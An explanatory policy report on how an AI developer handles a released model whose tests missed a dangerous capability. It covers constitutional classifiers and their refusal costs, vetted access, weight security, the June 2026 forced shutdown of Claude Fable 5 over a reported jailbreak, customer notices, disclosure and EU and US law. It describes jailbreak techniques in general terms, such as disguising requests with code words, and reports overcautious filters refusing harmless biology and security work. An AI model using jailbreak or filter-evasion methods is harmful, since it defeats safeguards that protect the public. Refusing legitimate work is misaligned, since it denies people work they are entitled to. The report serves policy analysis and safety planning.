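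Anthropic had decided to prepare these safeguards after releasing its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not need them. A developer that discovers a missed capability would not have that head start unless it had already built the safeguards for another model. By late 2026, the leading developers had done so for biology and hacking, which makes a quick response in those fields much more realistic than when Anthropic wrote clause (2d).

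### What classifiers stop, and what they cost

The first generation of these classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, was effective but expensive. The paper's successor shows how much the classifiers improved in a year.

| | First generation, 2025 | Second generation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts |
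| Universal jailbreaks | One found in a public contest | None found in 1,700 hours of expert attack |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more than before | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes most of the saving to screening in two stages. First, a probe that needs very little computing reads the main model's internal activity as it writes. If the probe finds something suspicious, a larger classifier examines the request and answer together. For example, an attacker might have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavourings". The answer would look innocent on its own, but the classifier also sees the request that set up the code. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the system, reports that it needs 3.5% of the extra computing the previous generation needed.

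The newer system would refuse about 500 of every million harmless requests, compared with roughly 3,800 extra refusals per million under the old one. Attackers who get past the safeguards may also get worse help. Some jailbreaks cut a model's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to 32%, though others lowered it less.

The two attack figures aren't directly comparable, because *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used automated tests for the first, while the second comes from later attempts by people. Neither measures how likely a real terrorist would be to succeed. Still, the results are strong evidence that a classifier can make dangerous help much harder to get with little effect on ordinary users.

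A classifier built in an emergency would probably be much cruder. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a filter that Anthropic had spent a year refining and that covers a narrow set of weapons-related requests. Fable 5's launch in June 2026 is a better guide to what a hurried developer could expect. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at first, because otherwise it would have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. It set the filter to catch many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. In August, a narrower filter cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and drug design were still passed to that model, so professional biologists could not rely on Fable 5 for their work.

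Anthropic reported in its announcement of Fable 5 that its filters for all subjects combined triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate varies widely between customers, and a security researcher might trigger the filters in most sessions while a novelist never does. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who complained that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post".

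Safeguards can also make a model worse at unrelated work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable has stricter filters. Paddo reports that Fable's hacking safeguards lowered its score by 5.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work, on tasks that did not involve hacking. Anthropic had by then reduced false alarms in this area by 60%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’*.

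The broad filters held up well. Before release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break Fable 5's hacking safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. But the same filters can hide future mistakes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations said they could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. A developer therefore needs to give trusted testers a version without the filters.

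### Access for people the developer has vetted

A broad block does the most harm to people with good reasons to work on a dangerous subject, such as vaccine researchers and the engineers who defend hospital computers. The developer can exempt these people through vetted access and keep the block for everyone else.

For Opus 4, Anthropic considered organisations it already had a relationship with for exemptions from only certain filters. It checked that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its rules in the past. It continued to monitor exempted customers and could switch the filters back on. Anthropic has since opened a programme for life scientists, and selected security organisations can use abilities in Mythos 5 that are withheld in Fable 5.

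OpenAI used a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This made it the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

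OpenAI let the public use Astra for defensive work, such as reviewing code for weaknesses, but blocked them from using it to create exploits, as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and approved defenders were to get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI had done something similar in April, when it gave the highest tiers of an earlier programme a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* (2026).

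Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and later checks were meant to catch some of the rest. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seemed risky, which spares other customers some of the inconvenience. OpenAI also monitored Astra whenever it used tools, in case it took harmful actions on its own. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitoring has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. OpenAI warned customers that the checks could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

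Because Astra was not yet on sale, a slow approval process only delayed access. If a developer finds an ability that testing missed in a model already on sale, legitimate users lose their existing access until they pass the checks. Vetting 5,000 organisations at two hours each would take 25 full-time staff ten weeks. The developer would have to start with hospitals and other customers for whom a delay is dangerous, and a list drawn up in advance would save most of that time.

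Vetting also can't guarantee that only approved people use an account, and an exempt account is a more valuable target for thieves than an ordinary one.

### Weights stored under the weaker standard

Because filters do nothing about a stolen copy, a missed capability may require better security as well.

Under version 2.2, the required safeguards depended on the model's ability. A model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons needed both the ASL-3 deployment and security standards. A model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher needed the security standard and a written case that its own goals did not make it dangerous. If the ability that tests missed was in AI research, customers might notice no change while the company rushed to protect the weights.

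One interim security measure Anthropic suggested was storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. This suits a model that is out of service, but is difficult for one in use, because its weights have to be on machines that answer customers, sometimes in another company's data centres. For those copies, the developer would probably have to rely on measures such as limiting outgoing data and staff access. Anthropic promised to delete the weights if it could not protect them adequately. Deleting them would end the service permanently unless it trained the model again.

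Withdrawing a model therefore doesn't remove the risk, since the stored weights remain worth stealing. New security also can't recover a copy stolen while the weaker standard applied, so the developer should search its old access records for signs of theft as soon as it discovers the dangerous ability.

Anthropic also committed to meeting the security standard before training any model at least as capable as the one that required it. A mistake about one released model could therefore have halted work on its successors. This gave the company a strong reason to have the security ready early, but also a reason to hope that the alarming test result was wrong.

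### How little is enough?

"Minimum" can be read in two ways. It may mean the least disruptive of the measures that make the service safe, or the least the developer can do without having to close it. The two readings lead to different choices when a public chatbot can give serious help with a pathogen:

| Measure | Effect on customers | Does it stop the dangerous help? |
|---|---|---|
| Review conversations the next day | Almost none | No, the user already has the answer |
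| Send all biology questions to a retested weaker model | Biology users get worse answers | Mostly, if the filter withstands jailbreaks |
| Withdraw the model | Everyone loses it | Yes, unless someone has the weights |

A developer looking for the least disruptive measure that was safe enough would choose the second option, provided the filter had held up under attack. If it hadn't, the developer would have to withdraw the model. A developer that only wanted to keep the service running would choose the first option.

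The wording of clause (2d) favours the safer reading, because the safeguards had to allow "responsible" service. But Anthropic set no standard for what was responsible, so a company under commercial pressure could have persuaded itself that next-day reviews were enough. Version 2.2 largely closed this gap by requiring interim measures to provide the same assurance as the full standard. Anthropic would choose the option that changed customers' experience least, but only from those that met the safety criteria.

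Taken literally, the stricter wording, "the same level of assurance", might rule out every quick measure except withdrawal. Anthropic's confidence in the ASL-3 standard was supposed to come from studying possible attacks, having experts try to break the safeguards and checking that the company could repair them quickly. Anthropic can't test a new measure that thoroughly in three days.

A developer can partly make up for missing evidence by choosing a broader safeguard. It needs months of testing to trust a filter that separates vaccine research from weapons research, but to trust one that blocks all biology, it mainly needs to know that the filter detects biology and resists attempts to disguise it. Anthropic chose the broader option with Fable 5. A safeguard built quickly will therefore usually have to be broad to be safe, and most of the disruption will fall on customers who work on the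 blocked subject. A developer that says its quickly built filter hardly affects users should be able to show unusually good test results.

### When a temporary measure has no end date

Interim measures under version 2.2 could last indefinitely. Anthropic promised to act promptly until the full safeguards were in place but set no deadline for them. It also promised to review and re-approve the full ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, but made no such promise for interim measures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they did not need either body's consent.

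If the temporary measure is as safe as the permanent one, it may not matter how long it lasts. A fixed deadline could do harm by pushing the developer to replace a crude but working filter with a precise one it hasn't finished testing. Customers will also complain about a broad filter, which gives the developer a commercial reason to improve it. Fable 5's biology filter improved within two months of launch.

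That pressure works only on measures customers notice. Nobody outside the company would complain about weak monitoring or weights on a poorly protected server, so those are the stopgaps most likely to stay. A measure can also become less safe over time, as attackers share what they have learned and new techniques draw more capability out of the model. An assurance that was justified when it was given may therefore not hold six months later.

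Putting an expiry date on the approval rather than on the measure would deal with both problems. The chief executive's approval might lapse after 90 days unless the board renewed it based on new test attacks by outside experts. A crude filter could stay for as long as necessary if it still worked, but if a measure had stopped working, the company would have to add something stronger or withdraw the model.

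## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was switched off in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic cut off every customer's access to it, and the model stayed offline for more than 18 days. The company also withdrew Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The US government forced the withdrawal, and the dispute was over a reported jailbreak that might let the public use the model's hacking ability. Nobody had underestimated the model, and Anthropic had publicised that ability at launch. Anthropic had written clause (2d) for a different situation, in which it would discover that its own tests had missed an ability and decide for itself what to do.

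The episode therefore can't show whether a developer would act promptly on bad news about its own tests, but it does show what a sudden withdrawal is like for customers and how long a leading developer can take to bring a model back. Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the US government had apparently never forced a commercial AI product offline before.

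| Date | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A small group of trusted organisations | Everyone |
| 12 June, late evening | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Organisations on a government-approved list, once Anthropic reconnected them | No customers |
| 1 July | A set of US organisations, with talks on adding others | Everyone, first on Anthropic's own services and later through cloud companies |

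### From launch to shutdown

In April, Anthropic had released an earlier model of this class, Mythos Preview, only to organisations that defend networks and important software, through Project Glasswing. By June, Anthropic considered its safeguards strong enough for a general release. It gave Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. In launch tests, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, but nobody in those tests tried to get round the filters.

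Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, told US officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on the morning of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat.

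A formal order from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m., while the models were still running. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence to export either model to any country or provide it to any "foreign person", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). That term covered people in the United States who were neither citizens nor lawful residents, including some of Anthropic's own staff.

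Lutnick's order did not bar Americans from using the models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. An email address and a payment card don't establish immigration status. Anthropic knew every organisation that had Mythos 5, but it had the same problem there because those organisations may employ foreigners.

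Business customers would have had trouble sorting their users by citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that foreign employees could reach a restricted model indirectly, through a sales or coding tool that sends it requests in the background. Another law firm, Steptoe, raised the possibility in *The Weekly Inference* that global companies would have to base staff access to tools on citizenship instead of role.

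A developer acting on its own finding could decide which accounts to cut off using records it already has, such as which accounts can fine-tune the model. If the decision depends on facts it never collected, it may have to cut off everyone, as Anthropic did.

### What customers met

Anthropic gave customers little warning. It posted the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m., according to a copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 p.m., AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

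The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. He got a normal reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error at 9:59. The error included a notice that the model was unavailable, a recommendation to use Opus 4.8 and a link to Anthropic's statement. Anthropic cut him off a little over four and a half hours after receiving the order and 69 minutes after the status notice.

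Many people learned of the shutdown only afterwards. Let's Get Spatial's *Fable 5 and the Friday Night Shutdown* describes finding an email about it on Saturday morning. According to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), Netlify, a web-hosting company that offered access to Fable 5, told customers at 4:25 a.m. that requests were failing. That was more than six hours after Willison lost access.

People running long jobs had the most to lose. Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as able to work alone for longer than any earlier Claude model. Software halfway through such a job at ten o'clock would have received an error at its next request, with no time to finish or hand over the work.

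Customers could switch to Opus 4.8, which was already on sale and already receiving the requests that Fable 5's filters blocked. But Willison's requests failed outright instead of moving to Opus 4.8, so a business using the API in the same way had to change its software. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for indirect references to Fable 5 as well as direct ones, because some products automatically adopt the newest model and a company could have come to depend on Fable 5 without choosing it. The firm also warned that companies that switched might need to check again that they were complying with their promises to customers, data rules and industry regulations.

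A fallback model also needs enough computing capacity for all the users who switch to it at once. Claude's status log, as copied by IsDown (2026), lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 p.m., four minutes after Willison's access ended. The timing may be a coincidence, since the log gives no cause and Opus 4.8 had errors earlier that week too.

The disruption would probably have been much worse if Fable 5 had been on sale for six months, because more businesses would have built it into their products. A developer that discovers a missed capability may well have had its model on sale for that long.

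Even so, the shutdown had drawbacks. Anthropic had included Fable 5 in its paid subscriptions at no extra charge for fourteen days, until 22 June, and subscribers lost the last ten. The Glasswing partners lost a tool for finding weaknesses before attackers do.

The shutdown also affected safety testing. Zvi noted in the AI newsletter post *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the ban on foreigners excluded the UK AI Security Institute. Its testers had come closest to a universal jailbreak before launch, so the order shut out some of the people most likely to find a serious weakness.

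### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to Karen Freifeld of Reuters. He did not explain to Anthropic how they might do so.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave a fuller account the next day, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He argued that only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from accessing the hacking ability of Mythos, and that Anthropic itself had campaigned for the government to regulate that ability like a weapon. He said that when a trusted partner found a way past the safeguards, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model.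 Sacks wrote that Amodei refused and that the administration then acted "reluctantly".

Tom's Hardware also relayed a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this in their talks about the jailbreak.

Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, it said the technique was narrow and the software flaws it had seen the technique uncover were minor and already known. It said other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so if one narrow case were enough to recall a model, the whole industry would have to stop releasing models. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases,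 but through a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

Anthropic later published some of that evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the far less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

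Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders normally need. More than 80 security executives and specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that the Amazon report did not demonstrate any unusual danger, but weaker evidence about how much further the same technique could have gone. A demonstration shows only the minimum that a technique can do. Zvi suggested a better experiment, in which someone using Fable 5 with the technique would search unpatched software for an exploitable flaw that Mythos had found but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. The person would not know where to look. Anthropic stated that the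 technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the tests it described used only the flaws in the Amazon report.

Whether the shutdown made anyone safer also depends on who was right. If Anthropic was, the government's order moved people from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If officials were right that the technique opened a way to Mythos's full ability, Opus 4.8 was a much safer substitute. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

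On the published evidence, Anthropic had the stronger technical argument. But it was judging an unfavorable finding about its own newest product, days after launch, and it decided to keep the product on sale. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of overconfidence and said that fixing the problem or pausing access would have prevented the order. A developer that learns its tests missed a capability would face the same temptation to treat an unwelcome result as minor, and there might be no outsider to challenge that judgment.

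The government's process was not a good example to follow either. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives had asked the Commerce Department to identify its legal authority (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026, from Rep. Liccardo's office).

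That authority is doubtful. Fable 5's users send questions over the internet and get answers, but they don't receive the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this as an export of the model's technology stretches the rules considerably. That reading would be easier to defend if a foreign company could copy the model's abilities by questioning it repeatedly, but existing rules on software don't treat the mere possibility of copying as an export. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

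### How the models came back

The first customers regained access after two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time. Because officials approved whole organisations, nobody had to check each user's passport any longer. This suited Mythos 5, which had a small number of known customers, but it would not have worked for Fable 5, which Anthropic had offered to hundreds of millions of people.

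For Fable 5, Anthropic trained another classifier to detect the technique in the Amazon report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may answer, but without enough detail to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers considered both "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported their view accurately, it supports the company's position, because the researchers worked for the department that had imposed the controls.

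Fable 5 kept the ability to find the flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* pointed out that the new filter recognises one kind of request and doesn't block techniques that nobody has found yet. That may be enough to fix a jailbreak, but not to make a model safe when testing has failed to bring out its full abilities.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *American Government Takes Down Claude*, Zvi had expected that Anthropic could block a single technique by the Monday after the shutdown. Fable 5 returned more than two weeks after that Monday, although Anthropic's technical staff were meeting officials almost every day. Neither side has said how much of the time went on building the filter and how much on testing and negotiation.

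Anthropic also had advantages that a developer whose tests missed a capability might lack. It had a working example of the problem and existing hacking filters to build on, and before launch it had doubled the staff working on these safeguards. But a developer acting on its own finding might not have to wait for a government to approve the fix.

Anthropic could perhaps have kept Fable 5 available by temporarily blocking a much wider range of requests about code while it built a more precise filter. Zvi made a similar argument, writing that a model usable in 90% of cases instead of 95% was far better than no model. Sacks described a choice between fixing the jailbreak and withdrawing the model. Whether officials would have accepted a broader filter depends on what they meant by a fix, because Anthropic could not promise that nobody would find another technique after it blocked this one.

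It is also unclear what finally satisfied the government. The solution was not to exclude foreign users, since Fable 5 came back to users around the world. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that nobody had explained which technical or policy changes had met the department's concerns. The next developer in this position will therefore not know what it has to do to get its model back.

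### The terms of return

Customers got back a slightly more restricted model. Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it did not publish a rate. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that coding had become more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions. The new classifier explains only the first complaint, since Fable 5 had been passing most biology questions to Opus 4.8 from the start.

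Many subscribers could at first use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and had to buy credits to use more. Anthropic planned to end this arrangement on 7 July but extended it, and its *Claude Fable models on your plan* gives 19 July as the final date. The extension gave subscribers more days than they had lost, but with a tighter limit on use.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its own engineers available to help test both. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It also promised dedicated staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard. It did not specify how early the access would be or how much computing power it would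 provide.

To catch problems sooner, Anthropic opened a programme through which security researchers can report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
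|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives help that existing tools and weaker models can't |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs little skill or effort to use the result |
| Discoverability | The technique is easy to find or already public |

For the most severe cases, such as an attack that is already devastating power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. This is more definite than "rapidly" in clause (2d), although confirming the severity could take days.

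The scale would not by itself have prevented the June dispute, because the two sides disagreed about the first criterion, capability gain. Anthropic would have given the Amazon technique a low score, while Sacks thought anything giving access to what he called a cyberweapon had to be serious. Someone both sides trust would have to test the technique within hours to settle such a disagreement before a shutdown. CAISI might have been able to do that, but Anthropic did not report its assessment until 30 June, when Fable 5 had been offline for almost 18 days.

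## What must customers and authorities be told, and what must follow?

In clause (2d), Anthropic promised affected customers "transparency and support" without describing either. A developer could claim to have been transparent after emailing a hospital about "temporary changes to some features", even if the hospital still didn't know whether its discharge letters would print the next morning.

### What a useful notice contains

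A customer that loses part of a model has to decide whether to carry on, switch to another model or go back to doing the work by hand. To decide, it needs to know what the developer is restricting, from what time, for how long, what to use instead and whom to contact. Suppose again that careful prompting has drawn help with biological weapons out of a released model. The developer might write to the drug company that fine-tunes it:

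> From 18:00 UTC today, you can't start new fine-tuning jobs on this model. From 09:00 UTC tomorrow, an older model will answer requests about biology. To avoid errors, turn on the fallback setting described in the attached guide. We don't yet know when we will lift these limits. We will write again by noon on Friday, even if nothing has changed. Please keep all your logs from the past six months. For urgent problems, call the number below, which we staff day and night.

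The end date is the hardest part to get right because the developer rarely knows it. A fixed time for the next update is more useful than an optimistic guess at the end date because the customer can plan around the update. The developer asks for the logs because the customer may hold the only record of how people used the model. The timing of the notice also matters. Some Fable 5 customers learned of the June 2026 shutdown only the next morning.

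O'Brien and colleagues propose sorting customers into individual subscribers, commercial users and safety-critical users before anything goes wrong, so that staff can reach the safety-critical users first. For individual subscribers, they think a public announcement, an email and a later update on the website may be enough. They suggest that the wording could follow US rules on product recall notices, if an AI model counts as a consumer product.

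A customer with nothing to switch to needs more than notice, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on a fallback with safety-critical customers in advance and write it into the contract. The fallback might be an earlier model, ordinary software or a person. The hospital, for instance, could keep a template letter that staff fill in by hand.

### How much to reveal, and when

Customers will also want to know why the developer is restricting the model. If the developer explains which prompts bring out the dangerous ability, it tells every account on its mailing list how to use that ability, including accounts it hasn't checked yet. But if it gives no reason, resellers won't know what misuse to look for in their own logs.

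Computer security has a long-standing way of handling this conflict, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software reports it privately. The companies whose products may have the flaw get the details, and any known remedy, before the public does, so that they have time to fix it. Applied to an under-elicited model, the same practice might look like this:

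| Who | What the developer tells them | When |
|---|---|---|
| Government specialists | The full finding, including the technique | Within hours |
| Cloud partners and resellers | Which restriction to apply, and what misuse to look for | Within hours |
| Safety-critical customers | What will change, and what to use instead | Before the restriction starts, if possible |
| Other customers | The same, with the general subject of the concern | When the restriction starts |
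| Other developers | Enough to test their own models | As soon as a secure channel is ready |
| The public | What the tests missed and what has changed, but not the technique | Once the safeguards have held up under attack |

The comparison with software is imperfect in two ways. Software users often have to install a fix themselves, so they need to know about the flaw, whereas an AI developer can add a filter for everyone at once. Most customers therefore need less technical detail. A software fix also usually removes the flaw, while a filter leaves the model's ability in place, so publishing the technique could be dangerous for as long as anyone can run the model.

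Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment, so it needs a time limit. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, sets one for findings by independent evaluators. A developer that has signed the code can't delay publication of these findings for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after learning of them, unless the case is exceptional, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. A finding about biological weapons would often qualify, and the chapter doesn't limit how long the exception can last. A sensible compromise would be to publish on time that the tests missed something and withhold only the method.

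### Who pays for the interruption?

A customer's contract determines whether the developer may restrict the model. In 2023, Anthropic's acceptable use policy reserved the option to restrict access if extreme misuse emerged. That wording suits a model that someone has already misused, but a model whose tests understated its capabilities may not have harmed anyone. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a specific clause allowing deployment corrections, so that a developer doesn't have to argue during an emergency about its right to act.

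Many service contracts also guarantee that the service will work for a minimum share of the time. A 99.9% guarantee allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month, so a shutdown of several days would far exceed the limit. O'Brien and colleagues worry that such terms could lead a developer to restore a dangerous model too soon, and they advise an exception for extraordinary cases.

A contract exception that frees the developer from all compensation would be unfair, because customers would then pay for the developer's testing mistake. But having to compensate them for every loss could give the developer a strong reason to dismiss a worrying test result as a false alarm. Suppose 1,000 businesses each pay $10,000 a month for a model and each lose $200,000 in income during an 18-day shutdown. Refunding the fees for those days would cost the developer $6 million, while covering the lost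 income would cost $200 million.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest different remedies for different groups, such as credit towards future use for individual subscribers and payment for business losses for commercial ones. They also want developers to settle the cost before release, so that it doesn't deter them from acting. Both aims are easier to meet if the contract guarantees a refund of fees and caps any payment for lost income. The cap would have to be high enough to give the company a reason to test carefully, and low enough that it could still afford to switch the model off.

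### Resellers and cloud partners

A developer often has no contract with the people who use its model, who may have signed up with a reseller or reached the model through a cloud company. The developer may not have their addresses, so its notice reaches them only after every company in between has passed it on. Netlify, for example, told its customers about the Fable 5 shutdown hours after it happened. A reseller's contract should therefore require it to pass on safety notices within a fixed time, perhaps an hour, and to name someone who is on call at night.

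Cloud companies may also run the model on their own machines, and some partners hold a copy of the weights. A halt on new customers works only if all of them apply it. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to record who has access to the model, how they access it, and where each copy runs, and to include partners that hold the weights in the emergency plan.

AI developers also need information from their customers, because a reseller may be the first to notice that one of its clients is doing something alarming. European signatories have to make it easier for users and companies that build on their models to report serious incidents, by telling them about any direct reporting channels.

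### What European law requires

The European Union has the strictest reporting rules for a newly found capability. Its AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to European Commission guidance, the rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, even if the company is based elsewhere.

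The central provision, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 55*, sets out the developer's main duties: to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice.

Under the code, a developer must tell the authorities about a dangerous capability even if it has harmed no one. Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. One of the code's examples is a development suggesting that the earlier risk assessment was "materially inaccurate", which fits a case where better prompting reveals an ability that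 the tests missed. The developer must also repeat the full risk assessment, except for any parts that are still sound.

The deadline for this duty is loose. The developer must finish the update within a "reasonable" time, then give it to the AI Office within five business days of its own managers approving it. If the reassessment takes six weeks, the AI Office could learn of the capability seven weeks after the developer did. The code already provides for a short interim report when a developer needs extra time to submit the full one. Requiring an interim report within a few days of any serious finding would remove most of this delay.

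The code also requires a new report every six months on a developer's most capable models, unless a model's capabilities "have not changed". Read literally, that exception covers a model whose tests understated its capabilities, since only the developer's knowledge of the model has changed. The important requirement in that case is the separate duty to correct an inaccurate assessment.

Fixed deadlines apply once a model has contributed to actual harm, or the developer has good reason to suspect that it has. The developer must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within 10, and serious harm to health, property or the environment within 15. The theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, even if the thief hasn't used them. After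 the first report, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Signatories must act as well as report. If a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary", add safeguards and reassess the risks before going ahead. When deciding what is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation. These requirements go further than clause (2d), because continued service depends on whether the risk is acceptable, not on whether the company has declared an emergency.

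In the Act, "withdrawing" an AI system has a narrower meaning than in everyday English. It means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall takes a system back from people who already have it, or disables it for them. Anthropic's halt on new customers resembles a withdrawal, and cutting off existing customers' access resembles a recall.

The Commission can also intervene itself. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand documents and information from a developer, and under Article 92 it can have its own staff or independent experts evaluate the model. Under Article 93, it can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making that request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer safeguards that the Commission then makes binding. Officials and Anthropic had no such procedure to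 follow in June 2026. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are new. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reported that the duties would apply from 2 August 2025, but that the AI Office could enforce them only from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for models already on sale when the duties began. The longer delay is unfortunate because developers tested those older models with weaker methods and are more likely to have missed something. The EU's Digital Omnibus package amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the official text as of 27 July marks no change to Article 93.

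### What California and New York require

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

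A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals the weights, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
- a catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.

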